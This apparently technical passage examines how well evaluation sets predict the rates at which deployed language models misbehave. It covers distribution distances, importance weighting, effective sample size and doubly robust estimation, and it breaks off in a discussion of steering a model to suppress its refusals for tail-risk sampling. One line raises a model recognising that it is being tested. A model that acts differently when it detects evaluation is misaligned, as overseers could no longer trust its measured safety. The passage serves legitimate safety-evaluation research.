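An integral probability metric is the largest difference between the evaluation and deployment averages of any function in a class $\mathcal F$. If $m$, the probability of misbehaviour on each input, belongs to $\mathcal F$, the gap in misbehaviour rates can't exceed this difference. Allowing every function between 0 and 1 gives total variation, and allowing only certain smooth functions gives MMD. Allowing functions that change by at most 1 per unit of embedding distance gives the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the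 other. If $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit, the gap is at most $L$ times the earth mover's distance.

These bounds can be much tighter, but we can't tell from unlabelled inputs whether $m$ is smooth. Smoothness is doubtful for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer. The Fréchet distance gives no comparable guarantee because it can be zero for two different distributions.

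### The Ben-David bound and its hidden term

The best-known bounds come from domain adaptation, the study of predictors trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem applies directly to misbehaviour rates. Consider a predictor of misbehaviour that always answers "no". Its error rate in any setting is the misbehaviour rate there, so the theorem becomes

$$r_Q \le r_k + d_1(P_k,Q) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_{P_k}|m_k-m_Q|,\; \mathbb{E}_Q|m_k-m_Q|\}.$$

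The last term measures outcome shift and is zero under covariate shift. The distance $d_1$ is twice the total variation, so this version is looser than necessary. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that uses total variation itself.

The theorem is hard to use because nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long conversations will rarely share an input, so simple counting would give a distance close to 1 even between two halves of the same log. A domain classifier, trained to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, gives only a lower estimate of the distance. The best possible classifier would be right $(1+\text{TV})/2$ of the time, and a real one may do worse, so if its accuracy is $a$, the estimate is $2a-1$. This can show that an evaluation set is far from deployment, but not that it is close.

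Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace total variation with a distance that depends on a limited class of predictors, $\mathcal H$. It considers only those groups of inputs on which two predictors in the class disagree. For a predictor $h$ with error $\varepsilon_k(h)$ in the test and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ in deployment, their second theorem is, apart from a term for sampling error,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_k(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_k,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal H}\,[\varepsilon_k(h') + \varepsilon_Q(h')].$$

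The joint error $\lambda$ is the combined error of the single predictor that does best across both settings. Unlabelled inputs aren't enough to estimate it, because it includes the predictor's error in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate it would not need to adapt a predictor from elsewhere. They ignored it in their experiments on product reviews because they judged it negligible there. That is reasonable for reviews, since most words of praise mean the same for a book as for a frying pan. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) treats a term of this kind as apparently inevitable in such bounds.

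For rare misbehaviour, the joint error can make the bound empty even under covariate shift. Suppose the model misbehaves less than half the time on every input. The best prediction for each input is then "no", because predicting misbehaviour on an input with a 2% risk would be wrong 98% of the time. If $\mathcal H$ includes the predictor that always answers "no", $\lambda$ equals $r_k + r_Q$. The bound on the deployed rate becomes

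$$r_Q \le 2r_k + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_k,Q) + r_Q,$$

which is true whatever the deployed rate is.

The sampling term can also be very large. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers on 1,600 words and word pairs, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. At 95% confidence with 5,000 reviews, their formula gives a sampling term of about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and they used the theory only to predict how error would change with distance.

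### Why rare misbehaviour defeats the guarantee

A total variation distance of 0.01 between an evaluation set and deployment allows their misbehaviour rates to differ by up to 1,000 per 100,000, even though it would normally count as an excellent match. At that distance, even the best classifier could identify an input's source only 50.5% of the time. All 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4 were rarer than 1,000 per 100,000 in real use, with rates from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns and a median of about 25.

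Hateful content occurred 39.0 times per 100,000 turns. If an evaluation set gave exactly this rate, the distance would have to be at most 0.00039 to guarantee that the deployed rate was no more than double. No classifier could then tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs with more than 50.02% accuracy. Reducing the standard error of the measured accuracy to the size of that excess over 50% would take about 6.6 million held-out inputs. By comparison, running the model on 100,000 deployment inputs should produce about 39 cases, with a standard error of about 6.

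The bound describes the worst case, so the real gap is usually smaller. For the misbehaviour rates to differ by 1,000 per 100,000 at a distance of 0.01, the model would have to misbehave on every input that accounts for the difference between the collections. This is implausible when one collection merely has more recipes, but less so when it has more deliberate attacks, because attackers choose inputs that make the model fail.

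Suppose 0.1% of deployment inputs are attacks that succeed half the time, and the model misbehaves on 10 of every 100,000 ordinary inputs. An evaluation set with the same ordinary inputs but no attacks is at a distance of at most 0.001 from deployment. The misbehaviour rate on this set is 10 per 100,000, while the rate in deployment is about 60 per 100,000.

### Why the nearest set can give a worse forecast

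A distance counts every difference in inputs, even those that don't change the misbehaviour rate. In an invented example, insulting outputs occur 2,000 times per 100,000 insult requests and 10 times per 100,000 other requests. Fabricated facts occur 500 times per 100,000 homework questions and 50 times per 100,000 other requests.

| Collection | Homework | Recipes | Insult requests | Distance from deployment | Insulting outputs per 100,000 | Fabricated facts per 100,000 |
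|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 30 | 320 |
| Set A | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.40 | 30 | 140 |
| Set B | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.02 | 70 | 320 |

Set B is 20 times closer to deployment than set A, but it overstates the rate of insulting outputs by a factor of 2.3, while set A's rate is accurate. For fabricated facts, set B's rate is accurate and set A's is off by a factor of 2.3. The best set therefore depends on the kind of misbehaviour, but a distance computed from inputs alone ranks the sets the same way for every kind. An evaluator who sees the shares can also consider which differences are likely to matter, which a single number doesn't allow.

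### Public safety benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how closely two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary chatbot use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, representing each text by its distinctive words and, separately, by a neural embedding. Using distinctive words, average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Using embeddings, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

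These similarities partly reflect how narrow the benchmarks are. Real queries cover so many subjects that two chosen at random may also have little in common, so low similarity to real queries doesn't prove that a collection is unrepresentative. MMD avoids this problem because it accounts for the variety within each collection. Kaur calculated MMD and a version of the earth mover's distance, and both confirmed that the benchmarks differ from real queries. But the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so they don't represent deployment in the same way either. These are not total variation distances, so a value of 0.02 doesn't mean the error in a misbehaviour rate is at most 2,000 per 100,000.

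Kaur also shows why a clean benchmark result is no evidence about deployment without some assumption linking the two. If harmful outputs come only from inputs that are almost absent from the benchmark but common in deployment, a model can pass the benchmark and still fail often in use. Even for inputs like the benchmark's, a clean result is limited evidence. If a model fails none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such prompts is 0.57%, or 570 per 100,000, which is higher than every rate in the GPT-5.4 study.

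Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, while deployment also includes deliberate attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as their designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

Kaur recommends reporting a benchmark's distance from each part of deployment separately. This also suggests a better use for adversarial benchmarks. If a share $\alpha$ of deployment inputs are attacks, the overall rate is

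$$r_Q = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{attack}}.$$

An evaluator could estimate the first rate from ordinary conversations and the second from an adversarial set that resembles real attacks. The forecast would then depend heavily on $\alpha$, which is hard to know without access to private logs.

### Do nearer sets work better in practice?

A distance that guarantees little could still help to choose between evaluation sets, and early studies found that it often did. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on product reviews made more mistakes on clothing reviews when the training reviews came from a more distant product type. Ranking the product types by distance was informative even though the estimated distances for books and DVDs were well above 0.5, so the bound guaranteed no better accuracy than tossing a coin.

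Razoux Schultz and colleagues used distances to choose which labelled reviews to train on. Their method combined four distances, including MMD and the earth mover's distance, with the classifier's error on the kind of text it was trained on. They set the weights by treating each labelled collection in turn as the target. With 20 Amazon product categories, the method picked the best of 19 sources 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random choice. With 13 more varied collections of reviews and tweets, it picked the best source 38.5% of the time and one of the five worst 15.4% of the time. Classifiers trained on the sources it picked had an average error of 33.7%, compared with 25.2% for the best source and 40.3% for a random one.

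Which distances were useful also changed between the two experiments. The weight on the earth mover's distance fell from 1.02 to 0.07, while the weight on a chi-squared distance rose from 0.13 to 1.13. An evaluator without graded results therefore has little basis for choosing one distance over another.

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, studied a problem closer to choosing an evaluation set. They wanted to rank 280 models that recognise the same person across different cameras, without labelling images from the new location. They ranked the models on other labelled collections and compared each ranking with the true ranking at the new location. In their main example, held-out images from the models' own training collection gave a rank correlation of 0.32, while other collections gave 0.53 to 0.84. Collections with a smaller Fréchet distance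 from the new location generally gave better rankings (the correlation between distance and ranking quality was −0.88).

They then built a new evaluation set by grouping images from many collections into 20 clusters and sampling more from clusters close to the new location. This raised the rank correlation to 0.86, compared with 0.73 for a random mixture. Using MMD instead of the Fréchet distance made almost no difference. Altering images to imitate the visual style of the new location did not consistently help.

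These results may not carry over to rare misbehaviour. Sun and colleagues tested the order of models, not the level of any score. They also ranked models on average performance over many images, where a small group of images can change the score only slightly. When misbehaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 turns, a small group of inputs can account for nearly every case.

Later work casts doubt on whether distances can reliably predict even ordinary accuracy. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) had reported a rank correlation of about −0.91 between Fréchet distance and the accuracy of image classifiers. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test. They used artificially corrupted images to learn how accuracy falls with distance, then tried to predict accuracy on collections that differed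 for natural reasons, such as sketches and video frames. Fréchet distance, MMD and domain classifiers all failed to predict accuracy reliably.

Guillory and colleagues cut the prediction error by 46% by using the change in the classifier's average confidence between the original and new images. This probably worked better than a distance because confidence reflects how the model responds to the new inputs, not only how they differ from the originals. No equally simple measure exists for misbehaviour, because a chat model's confidence in its next word does not estimate whether its answer is harmful.

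Similarity of subject can also mislead people choosing tests for language models. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items relevant to a described use. They ranked eight models on the items it found and on an existing benchmark for the same use. The two rankings agreed for some uses but diverged or even reversed for others, although human reviewers had judged the items relevant on average. On questions about Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on text-completion items.

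Diddee and colleagues trace such reversals partly to different scoring rules, which an evaluator avoids by using one grader throughout. But they also found that items on the same subject can test different skills, which is another reason not to match inputs on topic alone.

None of these selection studies measured misbehaviour rates. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who compared recent ChatGPT conversations with the older WildChat collection. Across three GPT-5-series releases, forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. But they didn't measure how far either collection was from deployment, and comparing two collections can't show whether any distance measure would correctly rank a larger group of evaluation sets.

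## Reweighting an evaluation set to match deployment

An evaluator can reweight an evaluation set that differs from deployment instead of discarding it. If the set has too many insult requests and too few homework questions, the evaluator can count each insult result for less and each homework result for more. With the right weights, and if covariate shift and overlap hold, the weighted misbehaviour rate equals the deployed rate on average, however far the set is from deployment. But weighting makes the forecast less precise, and when the set is far from deployment, the forecast can become too imprecise to be useful.

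### Why weighting works

With the importance weight written as $w(x)=Q(x)/P_k(x)$, the average of the weighted outcome relation over the evaluation set is

$$\sum_{x:\,P_k(x)>0} P_k(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P_k(x)}\,m_k(x) \;=\; \sum_{x:\,P_k(x)>0} Q(x)\,m_k(x) \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)\,m_k(x) \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)\,m_Q(x) \;=\; r_Q.$$

Cancelling $P_k(x)$ gives the second expression. By overlap, every deployment input can also appear in the test, so we can extend the sum to all deployment inputs. Under covariate shift, we can replace $m_k$ with $m_Q$.

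Without overlap, the weighted average leaves out every deployment input that the test cannot contain. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mandoline* that reweighting cannot fix this, because the test has no results for those inputs to weight. Suppose 5% of deployment inputs involve a new tool that never appears in the test, and the model misbehaves on 400 per 100,000 of them. The weighted rate is then too low by 20 per 100,000.

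In practice the evaluator has $n$ graded results, with $y_i=1$ for misbehaviour and $y_i=0$ otherwise, and can combine them in two ways:

$$\hat r_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i y_i, \qquad \hat r_{\text{self-normalised}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The plain estimator is right on average if the weights are exact. The self-normalised estimator has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but it still works if every weight is wrong by the same factor. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that neither estimator always has the lower variance. If some kinds of deployment input can't appear in the evaluation set, the plain estimator counts them as never causing misbehaviour, while the self-normalised one gives them the average rate of the rest.

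When the input record is a short list of categories, weighting reduces to post-stratification, which pollsters use to correct a sample with too many older voters. The evaluator measures the misbehaviour rate $\hat r_{k,g}$ in each category $g$ of the test and averages these rates using deployment shares:

$$\hat r = \sum_g Q(g)\,\hat r_{k,g}.$$

In the first section's example, insult requests made up 90% of the hard set and 0.5% of deployment. Their weight is $0.005/0.9 \approx 0.0056$, and the weight of all other requests is $0.995/0.1 = 9.95$. Applying these weights lowers the hard set's rate from 1,801 per 100,000 to about 20, the deployed rate.

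### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows $Q(x)$ or $P_k(x)$ for full conversations. Estimating each separately and dividing tends to work badly for inputs with many features, so most methods estimate the ratio directly from the evaluation set and the reference sample.

The domain classifier from the previous section can supply the weights. Suppose the evaluator pools $n$ test inputs with $N$ reference inputs and trains a classifier that gives each input a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the reference sample. By Bayes' rule,

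$$w(x) = \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs, an input it gives a probability $c=0.8$ of coming from deployment gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. The classifier has to give accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses, because raising $c$ from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes how often it guesses correctly but raises the weight from 99 to 999.

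Kernel mean matching skips the classifier. It chooses weights that make the weighted test inputs resemble the reference sample as closely as possible, as measured by MMD. KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and least-squares importance fitting both choose a weight function $\hat w$ from a family such as linear functions of the embedding. KLIEP solves

$$\max_{\hat w}\; \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \log \hat w(x'_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i)=1,$$

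where the $x'_j$ are reference inputs. This gives high weights to the kinds of input found in the reference sample, while the constraint stops all the weights from growing together. Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared error of the weights over the test distribution. Expanding the square leaves only terms that the evaluator can estimate:

$$\min_{\hat w}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i)^2 - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat w(x'_j).$$

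The choice of weighting method can matter a lot. Chen, Goel and colleagues took a classifier that detects toxic comments and changed how often the test comments mentioned different groups, such as women. Without weights, the estimate of its accuracy was off by 1.62 percentage points. Weights from a domain classifier cut the error to 0.03 points, least-squares fitting to 0.39 and kernel mean matching to 1.25. In a second experiment, blurry photographs were far more common in the target set than in the original set. The domain classifier cut the error from 1.74 points to 0.53, and the other two methods gave no improvement.

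These results are good for a classifier that is right most of the time, but they would be much less impressive for rare misbehaviour. Even 0.03 percentage points is 30 per 100,000, which is more than the median rate of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked in GPT-5.4.

### Weighting on slices instead of text

Weights estimated from full text or embeddings often fail because of differences between test and deployment prompts that are unrelated to misbehaviour. Suppose every test prompt ends with "Answer in one paragraph" and no deployment prompt does. Every test prompt then has a true weight of zero, so the evaluation set can't be reweighted to match deployment, even if the phrase has no effect on misbehaviour.

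Mandoline avoids this by having the evaluator write slicing functions, which are simple yes/no checks on each input. For a chat model, these could check whether tools are available, whether the request is framed as fiction and whether the conversation has more than 20 turns. Mandoline then estimates weights from the results of these checks alone. Ten checks have 1,024 possible combinations of results, many of which will be rare or absent in the evaluation set, so Mandoline doesn't estimate a separate weight for each. It assumes that the logarithm of the weight is a sum of terms for single checks and for pairs of checks the evaluator believes are related.

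Chen and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer if the slices capture every property that both affects the outcome and changes between test and deployment. As with the input record, the evaluator has to judge correctly which properties to leave out. For example, a phrase typical of exams might seem safe to ignore but lead the model to recognise a test.

On the blurry photographs, a single slice for blur reduced the error to 0.16 points, less than a third of the domain classifier's error. For the toxic comments, keyword checks (such as looking for "man" or "men") worked as well as human labels.

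The method also helped when the slices were clearly incomplete. Chen and colleagues used results from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to predict the accuracy of eight language models on MNLI, a more varied collection. The task in both is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their slices recorded the model's answer and its uncertainty. The average error was 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the domain classifier and 6.2 without weights. The largest error was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 for the domain classifier. On a simpler version of the task with two answers, all the standard methods did worse than no weighting, while Mandoline halved the error.

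Slices based on the model's own answers require running the model on the reference inputs, but not grading the results. An evaluator who can run the model but lacks the resources to grade its answers could slice by, for example, whether it called a tool or refused.

A harder experiment shows how much the choice of slices matters. In the target data, the second sentence always reused words from the first, which often misleads language models. The source data contained few such pairs in which the first sentence did not imply the second. With one slice for shared words, the accuracy estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9, and adding the domain classifier's output as a slice reduced it to 0.6. But Chen and colleagues could see which additions helped because they knew the true accuracy, which an evaluator choosing slices before release would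 not know.

### What weighting costs

A weighted average depends mostly on the items with large weights. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 conversations, of which only 10 are agent sessions, but agent sessions will make up 20% of deployment. Each agent session gets a weight of 200 and every other conversation a weight of about 0.8. The effective sample size is 246, which means that for many purposes the weighted set gives only about as much information as 246 conversations from deployment would.

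Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show why the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb E[w^2]$, matters so much. It equals the exponential of a Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the variance of the weights is this number minus 1. If no weight exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$r_Q \le \hat r_{\text{plain}} + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

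The last term is usually the largest. When $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is four times as large, an evaluator needs four times as many results to keep that term constant. This bound is too loose for rare misbehaviour, because even with 100,000 results and equal weights, the last term is about 770 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

For a rare outcome, it's better to calculate the standard error of the plain estimator directly:

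$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[w^2 m]-r_Q^2}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{M\,r_Q}{n}}.$$

In the agent example, suppose the model misbehaves in 500 of every 100,000 agent sessions and 10 of every 100,000 other conversations. The deployed rate is 108 per 100,000, but the forecast has a standard error of about 450 per 100,000. Usually none of the 10 agent sessions contains misbehaviour, and the forecast is far too low. If one does, it adds 2,000 per 100,000 to the forecast.

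Cortes and colleagues also show that the second moment of the weights can be infinite even for simple distributions. If the test and deployment data are both normally distributed, the second moment is finite only if the test data's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment data's. When the standard deviation is 1 for the test data and 10 for the deployment data, a few extreme test points get such large weights that they outweigh all the others.

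### How many results are enough?

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes a general guarantee that weighting is accurate if $n$ is much larger than $\mathbb E[w^2]$. This can demand far more data than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number needed is often close to

$$n \approx \exp\big(D(Q\,\|\,P_k)\big), \qquad D(Q\,\|\,P_k)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln w(x),$$

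where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds when the logarithm of the weight is about the same for most deployment inputs. A sample much smaller than this is likely to give a badly wrong answer for at least some outcomes, and a much larger one should be accurate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that we can read as a record of 100 independent yes/no features, each present in 50% of test inputs and 70% of deployment inputs. The divergence is 8.2, so the evaluator needs roughly 3,700 results, while the second-moment rule gives 2.8 million. With 200 such features, the divergence doubles and the evaluator needs about 14 million results. Adding features to the input record can therefore greatly increase the number of results needed, even when each feature differs only slightly between test and deployment.

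They also have a version for rare events, where the forecast has to be close to the true rate in relative terms. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this result, in which the divergence compares the test with only those deployment cases where the event happens. For misbehaviour, the required number becomes

$$n \approx \frac{1}{r_Q}\,\exp\big(\text{average of } \ln w \text{ over deployed cases of misbehaviour}\big).$$

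For inputs drawn from deployment, every weight is 1 and the formula gives $1/r_Q$, or 5,000 for a rate of 20 per 100,000. If all the misbehaviour comes from inputs that are 10 times rarer in the test set than in deployment, the requirement rises to 50,000, and if those inputs are 10 times more common, it falls to 500. A test set that differs greatly from deployment can therefore be the better choice, provided it has more of the inputs that cause misbehaviour.

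### Warning signs and clipping

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust a weighted forecast, but a high one doesn't show that the forecast is reliable. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula uses only the weights, not the outcome, so the same weights can work well for one kind of misbehaviour and terribly for another. The formula also can't return less than 1, even when the variance is infinite. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which studies how to compare language-model systems using logged data, reports that weighting can fail despite a high effective sample size.

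The standard error calculated from the weighted results can also be misleadingly small. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's example with 100 features, it stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even when the actual error was large. The inputs that contribute most to the true variance are rare in the test, so a small sample may not include any of them.

They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, with 1% as an example threshold. In the agent example, each agent session has 2% of the total weight, so the set fails. But they also describe a case that passes this check and is badly wrong. Suppose half of deployment consists of one kind of input that makes up only one in a million test inputs. A test of 10,000 will probably include none of them, and every other input has a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is then 10,000 and the largest share is 0.01%.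 The only warning sign is an average weight of 0.5 instead of 1, which self-normalising removes. An evaluator should therefore also look for reference inputs that resemble nothing in the test.

If a few weights are too large, the evaluator can clip them. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a common rule that caps each weight at $\sqrt n$ times the average weight, which guarantees a finite variance. In the agent example, this cap reduces the weight of each agent session from 200 to 100. One case of misbehaviour in an agent session then adds 1,000 per 100,000 to the forecast instead of 2,000, but the average forecast falls from 108 to 58 per 100,000. Clipping lowers the weight of inputs that are common in deployment and rare in the test, so it makes a model look safer than it is if those inputs are the risky ones.

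*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) proposes fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights and replacing them with smoother values from the fitted curve. This usually causes less bias than clipping. A shape parameter above 0.5 is also a warning sign, because it means that the weights have infinite variance. A sensible evaluator would report the forecast with and without clipping, since a large difference shows that the forecast depends on a few inputs.

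None of these checks can detect outcome shift, which can cause weighting to make an estimate less accurate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Weighting reduced the error in the estimate from 0.12 to 0.01 when customers became less active, but increased it from 0.09 to 0.16 when a simulated fault recorded half of the customers as inactive although their behaviour hadn't changed. The same could happen if a chat log failed to record that tools were available, because the evaluator would give more weight to conversations without tools even though users still had access to them.

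More flexible weights can allow for some outcome shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) lets the weight depend on the outcome as well as on a few features. Its method can estimate the weights without deployment labels, but only by assuming that the distribution of all other features, given the outcome and those few, stays the same between evaluation and deployment. This assumption replaces the covariate-shift assumption, and the evaluator can't fully check it either.

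### Combining weights with a model of the outcome

An evaluator can also forecast misbehaviour without weights, by training a model $\hat\mu(x)$ on the graded results to predict the risk of each input and then averaging its predictions over the reference sample. This fails if the predictions are wrong on deployment inputs. Doubly robust estimation uses weights to correct the predictions:

$$\hat r_{\text{DR}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat\mu(x'_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i)\,[y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)].$$

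The second sum measures how wrong the predictions are on the test and weights these errors to match deployment. If the evaluator fits $\hat w$ and $\hat\mu$ on separate data, the bias is

$$\mathbb E_{P_k}\big[(\hat w - w)(m-\hat\mu)\big].$$

The forecast's bias is zero if either the weights or the predictions are exactly right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply. For example, if every weight is 20% too high and every predicted risk is 10% too low, the forecast is off by only 2%.

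Ulichney and Coston extend this method to data where outcomes are missing for some cases. A hospital knows a blood-test result only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors tend to order tests for patients who seem ill. Let $D=1$ if the outcome is known and $\pi(x)$ be the probability of this for a patient with features $x$. If $L$ is the prediction model's error on a patient, its average error in the new hospital is

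$$\mathbb E_{P_k}\!\left[w(x)\,\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\,L\right].$$

Dividing by $\pi(x)$ gives more weight to patients whose doctors seldom order the test. This method requires covariate shift and a limit on the size of $w$. It also requires that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and that, given $x$, the decision to test doesn't depend on the outcome. The same problem can occur in AI evaluation when experts read only the transcripts that an automatic filter flags. The evaluator needs to send the experts some unflagged transcripts as well, or the forecast will leave out misbehaviour that the filter misses.

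Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on intensive-care records from four US hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at the other three, where patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment they used real patient features but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the model's true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its total error was consistently among the lowest, but correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and so did correcting only for missing outcomes at another.

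They then used real outcomes, including signs of heart problems and low blood oxygen. For two of the four outcomes, the model's estimated error changed substantially between hospitals. The uncorrected figure for one sign of heart problems was well below the doubly robust estimate at two hospitals. Many outcomes were missing, so nobody can tell which estimate was closer to the truth. Simple weighting gave noticeably wider uncertainty intervals.

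Double robustness doesn't protect against outcome shift, which is a change in the relation between features and outcomes. When Ulichney and Coston increased this shift in synthetic data, every estimator became more biased, and their doubly robust estimator did no better than simple weighting.

For language models, the predictions could come from a cheap automatic judge. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses this idea. It adjusts scores with signals that cost little to collect and weights them to match a stated mix of deployment inputs.

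### Predicting one code benchmark from another

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a language model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. The method embeds each prompt and trains two neural networks, one to estimate the prompt's probability under the old benchmark and the other under the new. The ratio of these probabilities is the prompt's weight. The method then clips the largest 10% of weights and takes a self-normalised weighted average of the old scores.

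The researchers tested four CodeLlama models, released in 2023 and 2024, on two collections of coding problems: BigCodeBench, with 1,140 problems, and a combination of HumanEval and its variants, with 992. They used each collection to predict the models' scores on the other. On CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's code resembles a reference solution, the errors averaged 1.1 points out of 100 and ranged from 0.3 to 1.9. They predicted the share of problems solved at the first attempt only for the smallest model, with errors of 2.1 and 2.2 points.

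These errors are less impressive than they look, because the two benchmarks seem to have had similar average scores to begin with. Shi and colleagues don't report how well the old benchmark's unweighted average would have done. But linear regression, one of their baselines, had a mean error of 1.7 points, and its errors were equal and opposite in the two directions, as they would be if it simply predicted the old average. If so, weighting removed only about a third of an already small gap.

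The result also depended on how much Shi and colleagues clipped. The four other clipping levels they tried gave average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points. They knew that clipping 10% worked best only because they had the true scores, which a forecaster would not have. The method also needs a lot of data, since errors reached 17 points when both sets had only 100 prompts. They did not test it across different programming languages or very different tasks. Their study therefore gives some support for predicting average scores on similar benchmarks, but little for forecasting misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs.

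### Oversampling dangerous inputs

An evaluator who designs the test can use weighting to estimate the deployed misbehaviour rate more precisely than they could from a random sample of ordinary traffic. Suppose 0.1% of deployment inputs are dangerous requests, and the model misbehaves on 2,000 per 100,000 of those and 0.1 per 100,000 of all other inputs. The deployed rate is then 2.1 per 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 deployment inputs would contain about two cases of misbehaviour, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 1.4 per 100,000.

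If the evaluator instead builds a set of 50,000 dangerous and 50,000 ordinary inputs, it should contain about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour. The weights are 0.002 for dangerous inputs and about 2 for ordinary ones, and the standard error falls to 0.45 per 100,000. A random sample would need about a million inputs to get the same standard error. The effective sample size formula gives only 50,000, because it ignores where the misbehaviour occurs.

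The weak point is the ordinary half. About 95% of the time, it will contain no misbehaviour at all, and the evaluator will report a rate of about 2.0 with an apparent standard error of only 0.06. Yet finding no cases in 50,000 inputs is consistent with a true rate of up to 6 per 100,000, so the deployed rate could be as high as 8. For a given test size, the best share for each kind of input $g$ is proportional to

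$$Q(g)\sqrt{m_g(1-m_g)},$$

where $m_g$ is its misbehaviour rate. In this example, dangerous requests should make up only 12% of the test, even though they cause 95% of the misbehaviour in deployment. An evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance but can estimate them from a small pilot test or an earlier model.

### Finding rare outputs for a fixed input

Oversampling inputs doesn't help to find a rare output for one particular prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They fix an input $x$ and use importance sampling to estimate $m(x)$, the probability that the model gives a harmful response to it.

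They first build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. If the original model produces output $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ and the unsafe one with probability $\tilde\pi(y\mid x)$, then

$$m(x) = \sum_y \tilde\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}\,g(x,y),$$

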